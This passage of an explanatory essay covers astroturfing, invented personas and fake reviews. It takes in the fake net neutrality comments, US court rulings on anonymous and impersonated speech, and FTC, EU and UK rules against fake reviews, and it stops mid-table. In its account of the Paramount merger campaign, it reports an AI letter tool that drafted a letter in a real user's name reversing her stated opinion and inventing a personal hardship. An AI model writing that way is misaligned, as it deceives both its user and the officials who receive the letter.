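Slightly more of the fake comments supported net neutrality than opposed it. A 19-year-old student in California submitted 7.7 million, using software and made-up names, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million. Conservative outlets gave the student more attention than others did, as in Hot Air's *NY Attorney General finds 82% of public comments on net neutrality* (2021). Unlike the student, the industry's contractors attributed comments to real people who had not expressed those opinions. Someone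 used the names of two US senators, the Democrat Jeff Merkley and the Republican Pat Toomey, who complained to the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, that the comments expressed "viewpoints we do not hold".

The industry campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect consumers' details for marketers, to recruit real people. The firms were supposed to attract people to their websites with gift cards and sweepstakes, ask them to support repeal, and submit a comment for each person who agreed. But nearly every firm "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the report, as quoted by Common Dreams (2021). Some reused names and addresses they had collected for unrelated marketing, and one took them from data that hackers had stolen and published.

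Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on the comments and letters, or about 47 cents each, a price that should have made the industry suspicious. Real letters at $25 each, the bottom of the 2001 price range, would have cost about $225 million. The comparison is rough because a comment typed into a web form takes less effort to obtain than a letter, but 47 cents is very little to pay for finding someone and explaining a telecommunications rule to them. A firm paid for each name makes more money by fabricating consent if nobody checks the names.

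James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reported, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. But it found that they had ignored warning signs, and its report, quoted by Law&Crime, expressed "serious concerns" about the conduct of the companies and their lobbying firm. Three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three more settled in 2023 for $615,000, while the companies that had commissioned the comments paid no penalty.

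Much of this came out before the official report. People searched the FCC's website, found comments in their own names and complained, and in 2019 reporters traced millions of comments to the industry's contractors, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. The commission had voted for repeal long before then. The fake comments probably did not decide that vote, since Pai had proposed the repeal himself and his party held the majority. The organisers seem to have had the more modest aim of giving Pai "cover", as the report describes it, so that he could point to public support for what he already intended to do.

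### Letters about the Paramount merger

In 2021, Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators caught the net neutrality comments because they were crude. They warned that AI would soon produce any number of comments that looked genuine.

In June 2025, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments, southern California's air quality regulator voted seven to five to reject a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", had generated the comments, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. The client was a public affairs consultant with industry ties, and Canary Media reported that environmental groups wanted an official investigation. In one follow-up, three of the five supposed senders who replied said they knew nothing about the comments.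 In another, a campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, reached four people on the list, and all four said they had not sent emails. These numbers are far too small to show how many comments were fake. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages.

The best-documented case so far concerns Paramount Skydance's $110 billion takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 11 others sued to block the deal in July 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger*, 2026). In August, Californians began receiving text messages from Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group formed about two months earlier. The messages urged them to tell Bonta that his lawsuit would lead to the loss of thousands of jobs in the state, because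 Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, had reportedly threatened to move the studio elsewhere.

Nobody outside the group has established who paid for the campaign. In The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026), Tanner Kelly, a director of the group who had registered as a California lobbyist the previous year, refused to name its donors but said that it operated "independently of Paramount". He rejected the word "astroturf" and pointed to "hundreds of real people" who had taken part. Warner denied funding the texts, and Paramount did not respond to questions. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) presents the group as Paramount's creation but gives no evidence of any payment.

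The evidence about the letters is stronger. Rachel Antell, a documentary producer who opposes the merger, described in The Contrarian how she used the group's website on 20 August. The site offered to help her write to Bonta and suggested that she mention a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled for money. She typed one sentence thanking Bonta for working to block the merger. The site's software, made by a company that Kelly had founded, returned a letter that carried her name and postcode and asked Bonta to drop his opposition. The letter also included a memory she had not supplied, of a time when "finding consistent work felt impossible".

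Antell did not send the letter, and the site let people review their drafts. Kelly replied that Antell had knowingly given a contrary answer to see what the system would do. She agrees that she understood the campaign's purpose. But he also told her she had "uncovered something that should not have happened" and that the group had strengthened its safeguards. When Antell tried the site again for a follow-up in The Contrarian, the survey was closed. She asked the group to check its earlier letters and warn people who had used the tool, but had seen no sign that it had done so.

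One test cannot show how many letters were wrong, and most users may have supported the merger and liked their drafts. The group also seems to have sometimes sorted people by opinion, as Microsoft's callers had. In its earlier campaign in Knoxville, Tennessee, according to one resident, its website wrote messages to local officials for people who favoured surveillance cameras but not for those who opposed them or were undecided.

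If Antell had pressed Send without reading the letter, Bonta would have received it from a real constituent at a real address, in wording that could be unique to it. It would have lacked the clues that gave away earlier campaigns. An official who called to check would have reached the woman who sent it, and only she could have revealed that the hardship and the opinion were invented.

On the day that Bonta sued, California's governor signed a law that extends the state's ban on creating a "fictitious appearance of public favor" for a government decision to companies that employ lobbyists or lobbying firms. The ban already covered the lobbyists and firms themselves. GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026) reproduces the text. The ban also forbids all of them to send officials messages in a real person's name without that person's consent, and a violation is a misdemeanour. California prosecutors may therefore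 be able to charge the company behind a fake campaign as well as its contractors, if they can identify the company.

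## When is it lawful to speak under an invented name?

California's law bars lobbyists from using a real person's name without permission. American courts give people much more freedom to speak under an invented name. The standard example is the Federalist Papers, the essays in which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay urged Americans to ratify the Constitution. All three signed as "Publius", while opponents wrote as "Cato", "Brutus" and "The Federal Farmer". Publius was the reverse of a sock puppet, since three men wrote as one and readers could not tell how many people were writing.

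In October 1787 the Massachusetts Centinel, a Boston newspaper, refused to print critics of the Constitution unless they left their names with the editor. One supporter of the Constitution had warned, anonymously, that agents of foreign enemies would fill the press with objections. Other writers attacked the policy as a threat to freedom of the press. Justice Clarence Thomas reviewed such episodes in his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) and concluded that the founders thought press freedom covered anonymous political writing.

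One of his examples is William Livingston, who used the pseudonym "Scipio" in 1784 to hide that he was governor of New Jersey. Writing as Scipio, he accused a state official of stealing or losing public money. When the official demanded his name, Livingston asked whether a free man had to produce "a certified copy of the baptismal register" before airing a grievance.

### Leaflets without names

In *Talley v. California* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles ordinance that required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people responsible for it. Talley had distributed leaflets calling for a boycott of businesses that sold goods from manufacturers who would not give black, Mexican and Asian workers equal opportunities. The leaflets gave an organisation's name, box number and telephone number but named no individual, and a city court fined him $10.

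The justices struck the ordinance down. Justice Hugo Black recalled John Lilburne, whom the English authorities whipped and pilloried for refusing to answer questions about secretly distributed books. He wrote that persecuted groups had sometimes been able to criticise oppressive laws "either anonymously or not at all". Tom Clark, one of three dissenting justices, wrote that he supported Talley's right of free speech "but not his freedom of anonymity". He argued that the Constitution does not mention anonymity and that nobody had shown Talley would suffer by signing.

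Margaret McIntyre's case raised the same question about an election. In April 1988 she handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name and others were signed "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A school official who supported the tax told her that Ohio required a name and address on campaign literature. The tax passed that November, and five months later the same official reported her. The state elections commission fined her $100. She died during the litigation, but her executor continued the case, and the Supreme Court ruled in her favour by seven votes to two.

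Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, gave several reasons why an honest person might write anonymously. Writers may fear that an employer or official will retaliate or that neighbours will shun them, or they may just want privacy. They may also think that readers who dislike them will judge the argument more fairly if they don't know who wrote it. Stevens compared this to law professors marking exams without seeing the students' names.

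The comparison works less well for a persona, because a professor who marks blind knows that the name is missing. Stevens quoted a New York judge who made the same point about an unsigned leaflet, whose readers "can evaluate its anonymity along with its message". The Americans who followed Jenn Abrams could not do that, because they thought they knew who she was. McIntyre's own signature was slightly misleading, but the Court did not treat it as deception. It suggested a group, although she had acted alone apart from some help from her son and a friend.

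Because the Ohio law restricted political speech, the Court applied "exacting scrutiny", which allows a restriction only if it serves an overriding public interest and is narrowly drawn to do so. Ohio said that its law informed voters and deterred fraud and libel. Stevens replied that knowing a private citizen's name does very little to help a stranger judge whether her argument is sound. Ohio already had laws against false statements in campaigns, including one that prohibited issuing statements "under the name of another person without authorization". The Court did not rule on that law, but mentioned it as a more direct way to deal with dishonesty than banning every unsigned leaflet.

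### Justice Scalia's objection

Antonin Scalia, who dissented with Chief Justice William Rehnquist, thought the majority had romanticised anonymity. It "facilitates wrong by eliminating accountability", he wrote, and avoiding accountability is usually why people want it. He argued that people who must sign a leaflet are less likely to lie in it, and that the authorities can see at once that a leaflet is unsigned, whereas proving it false takes time. He expected political tricks to become easier, and his examples included a fake mineworkers' union newspaper that a Republican campaign committee had assembled.

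Justice Scalia accepted that some people need protection, and would have exempted anyone who could show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals. McIntyre could not show this, since she had signed some leaflets and meant to sign them all. But frightened people would have to come forward and prove their case, possibly to the officials they feared. McIntyre may not have feared reprisals, but the official who reported her had opposed her in the tax campaign, and he reported her after his side had won.

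Scalia also pointed out that 49 states had laws like Ohio's, as did several foreign democracies. England's Representation of the People Act 1983 prohibited anonymous campaigning. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so an English leafleteer who objected to the ban would have had to persuade legislators to change it, while McIntyre's executor needed to persuade five judges.

### Why campaigns must report their spending

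In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required people to report spending on a candidate above a set amount, even if they spent it independently of the campaign. Ohio argued that if the state can require these reports, it can require a name on a leaflet. The Court gave two main reasons for treating the two requirements differently.

A spending report reveals less than a signed leaflet. The report shows how much someone spent and on what, whereas the leaflet shows exactly what its author thinks about a disputed subject, and is more likely to provoke retaliation. Large sums also create a danger that a leaflet does not. A candidate who wins may owe favours to the people who paid for the campaign, and the public can only watch for this if it knows who they are. Reports from independent spenders also stop a campaign from hiding its money by passing it through individual supporters.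 These concerns did not apply to McIntyre, whose case involved no candidate.

Scalia doubted that the reports were less intrusive. The federal law required the date, amount and purpose of payments and the recipients' names, which would often be enough to identify the message. He had a point, and the argument about corruption is stronger than the one about intrusiveness.

Most of the corporate campaigns in the previous section fall between these cases. Broadband for America spent far more than McIntyre did, but to influence a regulation, not the election of a candidate. The Court left room for rules covering such groups. It noted that it had upheld limited disclosure by lobbyists, and had suggested in an earlier case that the state may require corporate advertisements to identify their source so that people can evaluate them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that the ruling did not prevent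 a state from requiring speakers to identify themselves in "other, larger circumstances". Scalia complained that nobody could tell what those circumstances were.

In 1998 the village of Stratton, Ohio, began requiring door-to-door canvassers to get and carry a free permit, as described in FIRE's *Watchtower Bible and Tract Society of New York v. Village of Stratton*. Applicants had to give their names on a form that anybody could inspect at the mayor's office. The Jehovah's Witnesses, who canvass for their religion, challenged the rule. In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Soc. of N. Y. v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the rule took away applicants' anonymity. The Court said that preventing fraud might justify such a rule for people who are selling something or collecting money, but not for people gathering signatures or promoting an unpopular cause. This distinction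 is important for marketing personas because the law generally gives commercial speech less protection.

### Lying about oneself

An operator who invents a persona usually makes up a job, a home town and some experiences as well as a name. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, made up part of his past under his own name when he told a public meeting that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made that false claim a crime.

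In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found the Stolen Valor Act unconstitutional. The government argued that false statements have no value and so deserve no protection. Justice Anthony Kennedy answered that its examples came from cases about defamation, fraud and other harms that the law recognises, whereas the Act "targets falsity and nothing more". He worried that upholding it would let legislators make lying a crime on an endless list of subjects. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, replied that the Act threatened no worthwhile speech, and that Alvarez's own lawyer could not name a true statement it might discourage.

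The ruling does not create a general right to lie. National Review explained that there was no majority opinion. Kennedy and three colleagues applied the strictest test, while Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan applied a milder one, so a narrower law against harmful lies might well survive. The Digital Media Law Project (2012) also noted that laws against posing as a police officer or government official have long existed.

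### The Dead Sea Scrolls emails

A dispute over the Dead Sea Scrolls gave judges an unusual chance to compare invented people with impersonated ones. The ancient manuscripts were found in caves near Qumran, in the West Bank, and most scholars think a Jewish sect living nearby wrote them. Norman Golb of the University of Chicago argued that they came from libraries in Jerusalem, and that people hid them when the Roman army attacked the city in 70 CE. His son Raphael, a lawyer, thought that museums exhibiting the scrolls from 2006 onward were neglecting this theory, and he began an online campaign against the scholars involved.

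*People v Golb* (2014), decided by New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, describes the campaign in detail. Golb invented some of the people in it. As "Peter Kaufman, Ph.D.", he complained to the president and provost of Duke University about Stephen Goranson, a library clerk there who had criticised his father's theories. The provost replied that a supervisor was speaking to Goranson about his obligations. As "Jerome Cooper", Golb drew Bart Ehrman, a professor at the University of North Carolina, into an email exchange. He then published Ehrman's side of it on an anonymous blog, saying Cooper had been "good enough to forward" the messages.

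Golb also wrote under the names of real scholars. He opened an email account in the name of Frank Cross, a retired Harvard professor, and used it to tell four North Carolina scholars that "Bart" had "put his foot in his mouth again". He wrote to the trustees of a Toronto museum as Jonathan Seidel, a rabbi and professor in Oregon, attacking an earlier exhibition in San Diego and its curator, who was also curating the Toronto one. He also used Seidel's name to ask about 85 people to condemn "the continuing filth from Chicago", meaning his own father's work.

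The most serious emails concerned Lawrence Schiffman, a professor at New York University. Golb published an article as Peter Kaufman accusing Schiffman of plagiarising Norman Golb. He then opened an email account in Schiffman's name and sent the link to Schiffman's students, colleagues, dean and provost. The version for the dean and provost included the confession "It is true that I should have cited Dr. Golb's articles". A vice provost answered that he had asked a dean to investigate. Golb, still writing as Schiffman, forwarded this reply to the student newspaper and asked it not to mention the matter.

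Prosecutors charged him with 51 offences, and in 2010 a jury convicted him of 30. Appeals removed two thirds of the convictions.

| Charge | Jury, 2010 | After New York's highest court, 2014 | After the federal appeals court, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal impersonation | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Forgery | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Aggravated harassment | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity theft | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unauthorised use of a computer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
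| Total | 30 | 19 | 10 |

New York's impersonation law applies to anyone who poses as another person "with intent to obtain a benefit or to injure or defraud". Golb argued that the word "injure" could cover hurt feelings. The New York Court of Appeals agreed that a slight injury was not enough, but held that damage to a reputation was, since scholars may value their reputations as much as their property. It dismissed four convictions for opening accounts in other people's names, because an unused account does no substantial harm. It also dismissed a fifth, for an email in Seidel's name that only asked a curator for her views.

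The court struck down the harassment law, which had made it a crime to send a message with intent to annoy and in a way likely to annoy, and threw out Golb's convictions under it. It also overturned his computer conviction because that law was aimed at hackers, and he had used NYU's computers with a library membership. The identity theft charge failed because prosecutors had not shown that he falsified the university's records. The court upheld all ten forgery convictions because it found that he had deceived people.

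Chief Judge Jonathan Lippman would have dismissed all the charges. He wrote that it was hard to imagine a pseudonymous message that prosecutors could not reach under the impersonation law, and that people with injured reputations could sue. He added that the jury had never heard of the limits his colleagues were now placing on the law. *Dead Sea Scrolls Impersonation Case Convictions Partially Affirmed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, also criticized the decision, expressing surprise that the court had not discussed *Alvarez* and doubting that prosecutors could reliably separate temporary embarrassment from "real harm".

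Golb's later federal appeal partly bore this out. His lawyers, Kuby and Rudin, reprinted the appeals court's 2017 opinion in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The judges set aside his impersonation convictions over the Cross email and three of the Seidel emails because they could not be sure the jury had found that he intended to do more than annoy or embarrass. They called his purpose in the emails about "filth" obscure.

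The federal judges' most important correction was to the state court's reading of New York's forgery law, which punishes someone who makes a false document with intent to "defraud, deceive or injure". The state court had taken "deceive" to mean making somebody believe something untrue. On that reading, the federal judges wrote, people who posted product reviews under false names would be criminals, and so would whistleblowers who hid their identities and George Eliot, who used a man's name to make readers think she was a man. The judges therefore read "deceive" narrowly, to mean cheating someone or depriving them of something by deception, so that forgery would always require an intention to cause harm. Five convictions failed this test, and the five based on the Schiffman emails passed.

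Golb argued that he had been writing satire. His lawyers pointed out that Jonathan Swift and Benjamin Franklin had fooled readers with hoaxes, and that satire is less effective when it announces itself. They also cited Schiffman's testimony that "no one believed" the confession. The judges answered that someone has to recognize a parody as a parody. Golb was also writing to NYU from another account at the same time to request an investigation of Schiffman, which counts against his defence. In April 2018 a judge replaced his two-month jail term with three years' probation, which he had already served during his appeals, according to the Associated Press' *Case of Dead Sea Scrolls, online aliases ends with probation*.

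### Inventing a person and impersonating one

Golb accused Schiffman of plagiarism both in an article signed Kaufman and in emails written as if by Schiffman, but only the emails led to convictions that lasted. The federal judges wrote that his "anonymous and pseudonymous advocacy raises no issue here". Readers of the article could ask who Kaufman was, and Schiffman could deny the accusation. The emails looked like a confession, so Schiffman's own name made the accusation more credible, and he had to persuade people that he had not written them.

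Inventing a person is not a crime in itself, though an invented person can be part of a fraud or a libel. In New York, writing as a real person is a crime if the writer intends real harm, such as taking money, obstructing the government's work or damaging someone's reputation. Opening an account in someone's name and leaving it unused is not enough, and neither is writing a parody that readers can recognise.

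This line depends on whose name the writer uses and what the writer intends, so it doesn't always match the amount of harm. A Duke supervisor spoke to Goranson about his conduct because of complaints from a man who did not exist, and no conviction for that survived. In the net neutrality comments, the student invented names, while the industry's contractors wronged real people by using theirs. Both misled the Federal Communications Commission about how many Americans had written to it, but a rule against impersonation covers only the contractors.

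## When does marketing under a persona become unlawful deception?

Unlike Raphael Golb, many companies invent people openly. They break consumer law when the invented person misleads buyers about something that could affect their choice. The invented name usually matters less than whether readers think they are hearing from a character, an employee or a customer like themselves.

### Characters, pen names and ghostwriters

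Marketing through an invented persona can be lawful. Tony the Tiger has recommended Frosted Flakes since the 1950s, and shoppers know he isn't a real customer. House pen names are less obvious. Several writers produced the Nancy Drew detective novels as "Carolyn Keene", but a child who believed she was real still got the story she had paid for. Ghostwriting is lawful too. When a chief executive signs a column that the press office drafted, readers know which company is speaking, and the executive takes responsibility for the opinions.

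Betty Crocker is closer to unlawful deception. Washburn-Crosby, an American flour company, invented her in 1921 to sign its replies to customers' baking questions, and many people came to believe she was real. But she gave advice on behalf of a company that openly sold flour, so even readers who thought she was real knew who was paying for the advice.

Some brands now use computer-generated influencers. Lil Miquela, who has promoted fashion labels to millions of Instagram followers, had been on the platform for about two years before her creators made clear in 2018 that she was artificial. Even an openly artificial character can mislead people if she says that a moisturiser cleared up her skin, because she cannot have used it.

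### Why misleading advertising has less protection

The Supreme Court struck down the law that made Xavier Alvarez's lie about a medal a crime, partly because the law did not require the lie to harm anyone. Companies that mislead buyers can't rely on that reasoning. The Court's main test for advertising comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which an electricity company challenged a New York ban on advertisements that promoted electricity use.

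Under this test, a court first asks whether the advertisement concerns something lawful and is not misleading. If it is misleading, the government may ban it. If it is accurate, the government must show that it has a substantial interest in restricting it, that the restriction directly serves that interest, and that it goes no further than necessary. New York's ban failed the last requirement because it stopped the company from promoting even those products that would save energy.

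In a 1976 case about pharmacists' prices, the Court had given two reasons for treating advertising differently from other speech. Sellers know their own products, so they can check their claims more easily than a journalist can check a political story. They also need to advertise to make money, so the threat of a penalty is unlikely to silence them. Alex Kozinski and Stuart Banner attacked both reasons in *Who's Afraid of Commercial Speech?* (1990), arguing that many other claims are just as easy to check and that motives besides profit are also strong enough to keep people talking. Their objection has some force for advertising in general but little for a company that invents customers, because the company knows they don't exist.

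The government can also require advertisers to disclose uncontroversial facts if this reasonably helps to prevent deception. The Supreme Court held this in 1985, when it let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to add that losing clients might have to pay costs. The federal government can therefore make a company disclose that it paid for praise, even though Ohio could not make Margaret McIntyre sign her leaflets.

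Commercial speech is not always easy to identify. In the 1990s Nike used press releases and letters to newspapers and universities to answer criticism of its suppliers' factories. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued over statements he considered false. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was addressing potential customers about its own operations. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. Under California's approach, the sponsored blog about cheerful Wal-Mart employees might well count as advertising. The broadband industry's comments on net neutrality were much closer to political speech.

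### How American law defines deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

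The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was fooled or that the seller meant to fool them. If a seller addresses a particular group, such as children or seriously ill people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. But sellers are not responsible for every foolish reading. In a 1963 case about a swimming aid, the FTC observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that this does not make the name deceptive.

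Whether a persona is unlawfully deceptive depends mostly on materiality, which means whether the false claim is likely to affect a buyer's decision. A skincare writer's invented surname is unlikely to persuade anyone to buy a cream, but many readers would rely on a false claim that she is a dermatologist or has used the cream for a month.

Leaving something out can also be deceptive. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) cover material connections, which are ties between an endorser and a seller that could change how much weight people give the endorsement. Payment, employment, family relationships and free products can qualify. If the audience would not expect the connection, it must be disclosed clearly. An actor in a television commercial doesn't have to disclose her fee, because viewers assume she was paid. An employee who praises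 her company's music player on a discussion board has to say where she works, because other users will assume she is an ordinary listener.

The guides explain how the FTC interprets the law, but they are not law themselves. To win a case over a hidden payment, the FTC still has to show that not disclosing it was deceptive.

### The 2024 rule on reviews

In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the commission could not use its usual court procedure to get refunds for consumers. Under the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the commission can now seek both refunds and civil penalties in a single proceeding.

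The FTC's evidence that the problem was common included an investigation that found more than 4,500 merchants who automatically published only four- and five-star reviews. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, disputed the FTC's view that complying would cost honest businesses little. It submitted surveys of its members, one of which had only eighteen respondents, and the presiding judge found the evidence insufficient to show whether the costs would be small. The commissioners approved the rule 5–0, and it took effect on 21 October 2024.

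The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) reproduces the full text. A review is an evaluation that a customer, or someone posing as one, submits to a site or page that collects reviews. A testimonial is a promotional message that people are likely to take for a real customer's opinion or experience. "Fake" in the table means that the supposed customer does not exist, never used the product, or had a different experience from the one described.

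| Prohibited conduct | Who it applies to | What they must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, creating or selling a fake review or testimonial | Businesses | Not specified |
| Buying a fake review or spreading a fake testimonial | The business it concerns | Knew or should have known it was fake |
| Getting a fake review from staff or their close relatives for another site | The business it concerns | Knew or should have known it was fake |
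| Offering a reward for reviews that must be positive, or must be negative | Businesses | Not specified |
| Reviewing one's own business without disclosing the connection | Officers and managers | Not specified |
| Spreading a staff member's testimonial without disclosing the connection | Businesses | Knew or should have known of the connection |
| Seeking reviews from staff or relatives who then don't disclose the connection | Officers and managers | Discouraged disclosure, failed to ask for it, or ignored an omission they should have noticed |
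| Presenting a review site one controls as independent | Businesses | Not specified |
| Suppressing a review with threats or false public accusations | Anyone | For accusations, knew they were false or was reckless about it |
| Hiding negative reviews while implying that most or all are on display | Businesses | Not specified |
| Trading in fake followers, views or likes to exaggerate commercial influence | Anyone | Knew or should have known they were fake |

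Under a "should have known" standard, a business cannot escape liability by not asking whether its reviews are real. A company that paid 47 cents per review, the price the broadband industry paid per comment, would struggle to explain why it thought the reviews were real.

Disclosures must be difficult to miss, so one that readers see only after clicking a link does not count. The prohibition on fake independent sites covers a long-standing practice. In 2017, the FTC took action against trampoline sellers who presented their own websites as sources of unbiased trampoline ratings.

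The rule allows a business to invite all its customers to post reviews, and it does not make a website responsible for fake reviews merely because it hosts them. Sellers may remove abusive or irrelevant reviews if they apply the same standards to praise and criticism. The FTC also dropped a proposed ban on moving reviews from one product to a substantially different one, although it can still challenge the practice under the general test for deception.

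A court can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a guide by the law firm KJK, still gave this figure in August 2026. Beyond what the rule requires, the FTC Act allows penalties only if the violator knew that the conduct was deceptive and that a rule prohibited it, or if the circumstances fairly imply that they knew. A company that has received a warning letter with the rule attached will struggle to deny that it knew.

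### From Sunday Riley to Shein

Two settlements the FTC announced on the same day in October 2019 show what it could do before the rule. One was with Devumi, which sold fake followers, views and likes to actors, athletes and others who wanted to look popular, and had filled more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers alone. The FTC obtained a judgment of $2.5 million but suspended most of it after the owner paid $250,000.

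The other case concerned Sunday Riley, a cosmetics company whose staff had posted reviews of its products under invented identities on the website of Sephora, a beauty retailer. According to the FTC, the founder, also called Sunday Riley, had asked employees to write these reviews and to vote down negative ones, telling them that this led directly to sales. Her statement is strong evidence that the reviews were material. The FTC did not allege any fault in the products themselves. The company settled without paying any money or admitting wrongdoing, and two of the five commissioners objected that such a settlement would not deter anyone.

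The FTC took some time to use its new powers. In November 2024 it brought a complaint against Sitejabber, an AI-enabled review platform, and the case ended in a settlement. The reviewers were real, but the FTC alleged that Sitejabber had collected their ratings at the moment of purchase, before they had received anything to review. In December 2025 the commission sent warning letters to ten companies. It did not name them, but its template letter gives the example of a business that paid employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family.

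The FTC brought its first case under the rule in April 2026, against TruHeight, which sold supplements that it said would make children and teenagers taller. The company's "Max Height Kit" of gummies and protein shake cost $120. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, that customers had received free or discounted products in return for five stars, and that bots had commented on its Facebook and Instagram pages from the profiles of invented people. Ferguson and Meador (2026) noted in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that some reviews and testimonials on the site described children growing as much as six inches in a year. The FTC's final order sets a judgment of $4 million, but the company and its owners have to pay only $750,000 because they could not afford the rest.

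In May 2026 the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that allegedly posed as thousands of local repair businesses. The FTC, which referred the case, alleges that the company invented five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from actual customers, some of whom had waited at home for technicians who never came. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the complaint alleges that employees and close relatives also wrote reviews. The case matters for the future of the Consumer Reviews Rule because the government is seeking civil penalties.

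The FTC's October complaint against Digital Forensics Corporation alleges that the company paid Uber drivers to post invented testimonials with staged photographs (Smalley, 2026, in The Record). The company sold help to victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of someone who does not pay. It also allegedly refused partial refunds to customers unless they took down negative reviews. A federal court has temporarily stopped its business, according to the FTC (2026).

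The FTC sued the online clothing retailer Shein on 24 November 2026, and Shein agreed to pay $100 million. This is the largest settlement, and it involves no invented people. *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026) explains that Shein's system allegedly approved four- and five-star reviews automatically if they contained certain helpful words, but held back lower-rated reviews with the same words for further screening. Shein also allegedly suppressed reviews from shoppers who had returned their purchases. Even if every displayed review was genuine, shoppers would have had a false idea of what customers thought. The $100 million also covers late deliveries and claims about the origin of cotton, so it does not show how much the FTC thinks a company should pay for hiding reviews. The court has not yet approved the settlement. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission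 allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said Shein still disagreed with parts of the FTC's account.

Most of these are allegations that no court has tested. The FTC has also mostly chosen companies it accuses of cheating customers in other ways, by selling useless supplements or failing to send a plumber. It has not yet used the rule in a case like Sunday Riley's, where fake customers recommend a product that may be perfectly good.

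The FTC has been more lenient towards companies that make writing tools. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of letting subscribers generate false reviews, and Rytr settled. The commission cancelled that settlement on the day it announced the ten warning letters. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates (December 22-26, 2025)* (2026) reports that the cancellation was in line with the Trump administration's policy on AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the decision as a finding that Rytr was not responsible for any fake reviews.

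Besides the FTC, courts and an industry body handle complaints about these practices. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) mentions class actions under state law in Florida, California and Illinois, as well as challenges before the advertising industry's National Advertising Division. In another private suit, a resident of Washington, DC, accuses the betting site Polymarket of paying influencers to stage winning trades on sham websites, according to Law360's *Polymarket Accused Of Using Fake Wins To Woo US Users*.

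### The European and British lists

An annex to the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are banned in all circumstances. One is falsely claiming to be a consumer, or creating the impression that one is not acting for business purposes. Since May 2022, an amendment has also barred businesses from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements, and from stating that their reviews come from people who used the product without taking reasonable steps to check.

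A regulator who relies on this annex does not have to show that the practice was likely to change anyone's decision. Conduct outside the annex falls under the directive's general test, much like the American one, of whether a practice would be likely to mislead an average consumer into a different choice. Failing to make a commercial purpose clear can meet that test. National authorities enforce these laws. When several act together against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4 per cent of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned.

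Britain kept the ban on posing as a consumer when it left the EU, and went further on reviews in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025 the act has banned submitting or commissioning fake reviews, which it defines as reviews that claim to describe a person's genuine experience but do not. The ban also covers reviews that conceal an incentive, even if every word is true. Websites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep out both kinds, whereas the American rule exempts sites that only host reviews.

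The act also lets the Competition and Markets Authority decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Previously, the authority had to take the company to court. Google and Amazon gave the authority formal undertakings in 2025 to do more about fake reviews, after an investigation that began in 2021 under the old law.

### Five ways to sell a sunscreen

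Suppose that a company makes a sunscreen that works as well as the label promises, and promotes it in five ways.

| What the company does | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts as a cartoon | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Runs a branded blog by a fictional aunt | Lawful if readers won't take her for a real user | Lawful if readers won't take her for a consumer | Lawful if readers won't take her for a consumer |
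| Has an employee praise it without saying where she works | Deceptive, and usually a breach of the review rule | Unlawful in all circumstances | Unlawful in all circumstances |
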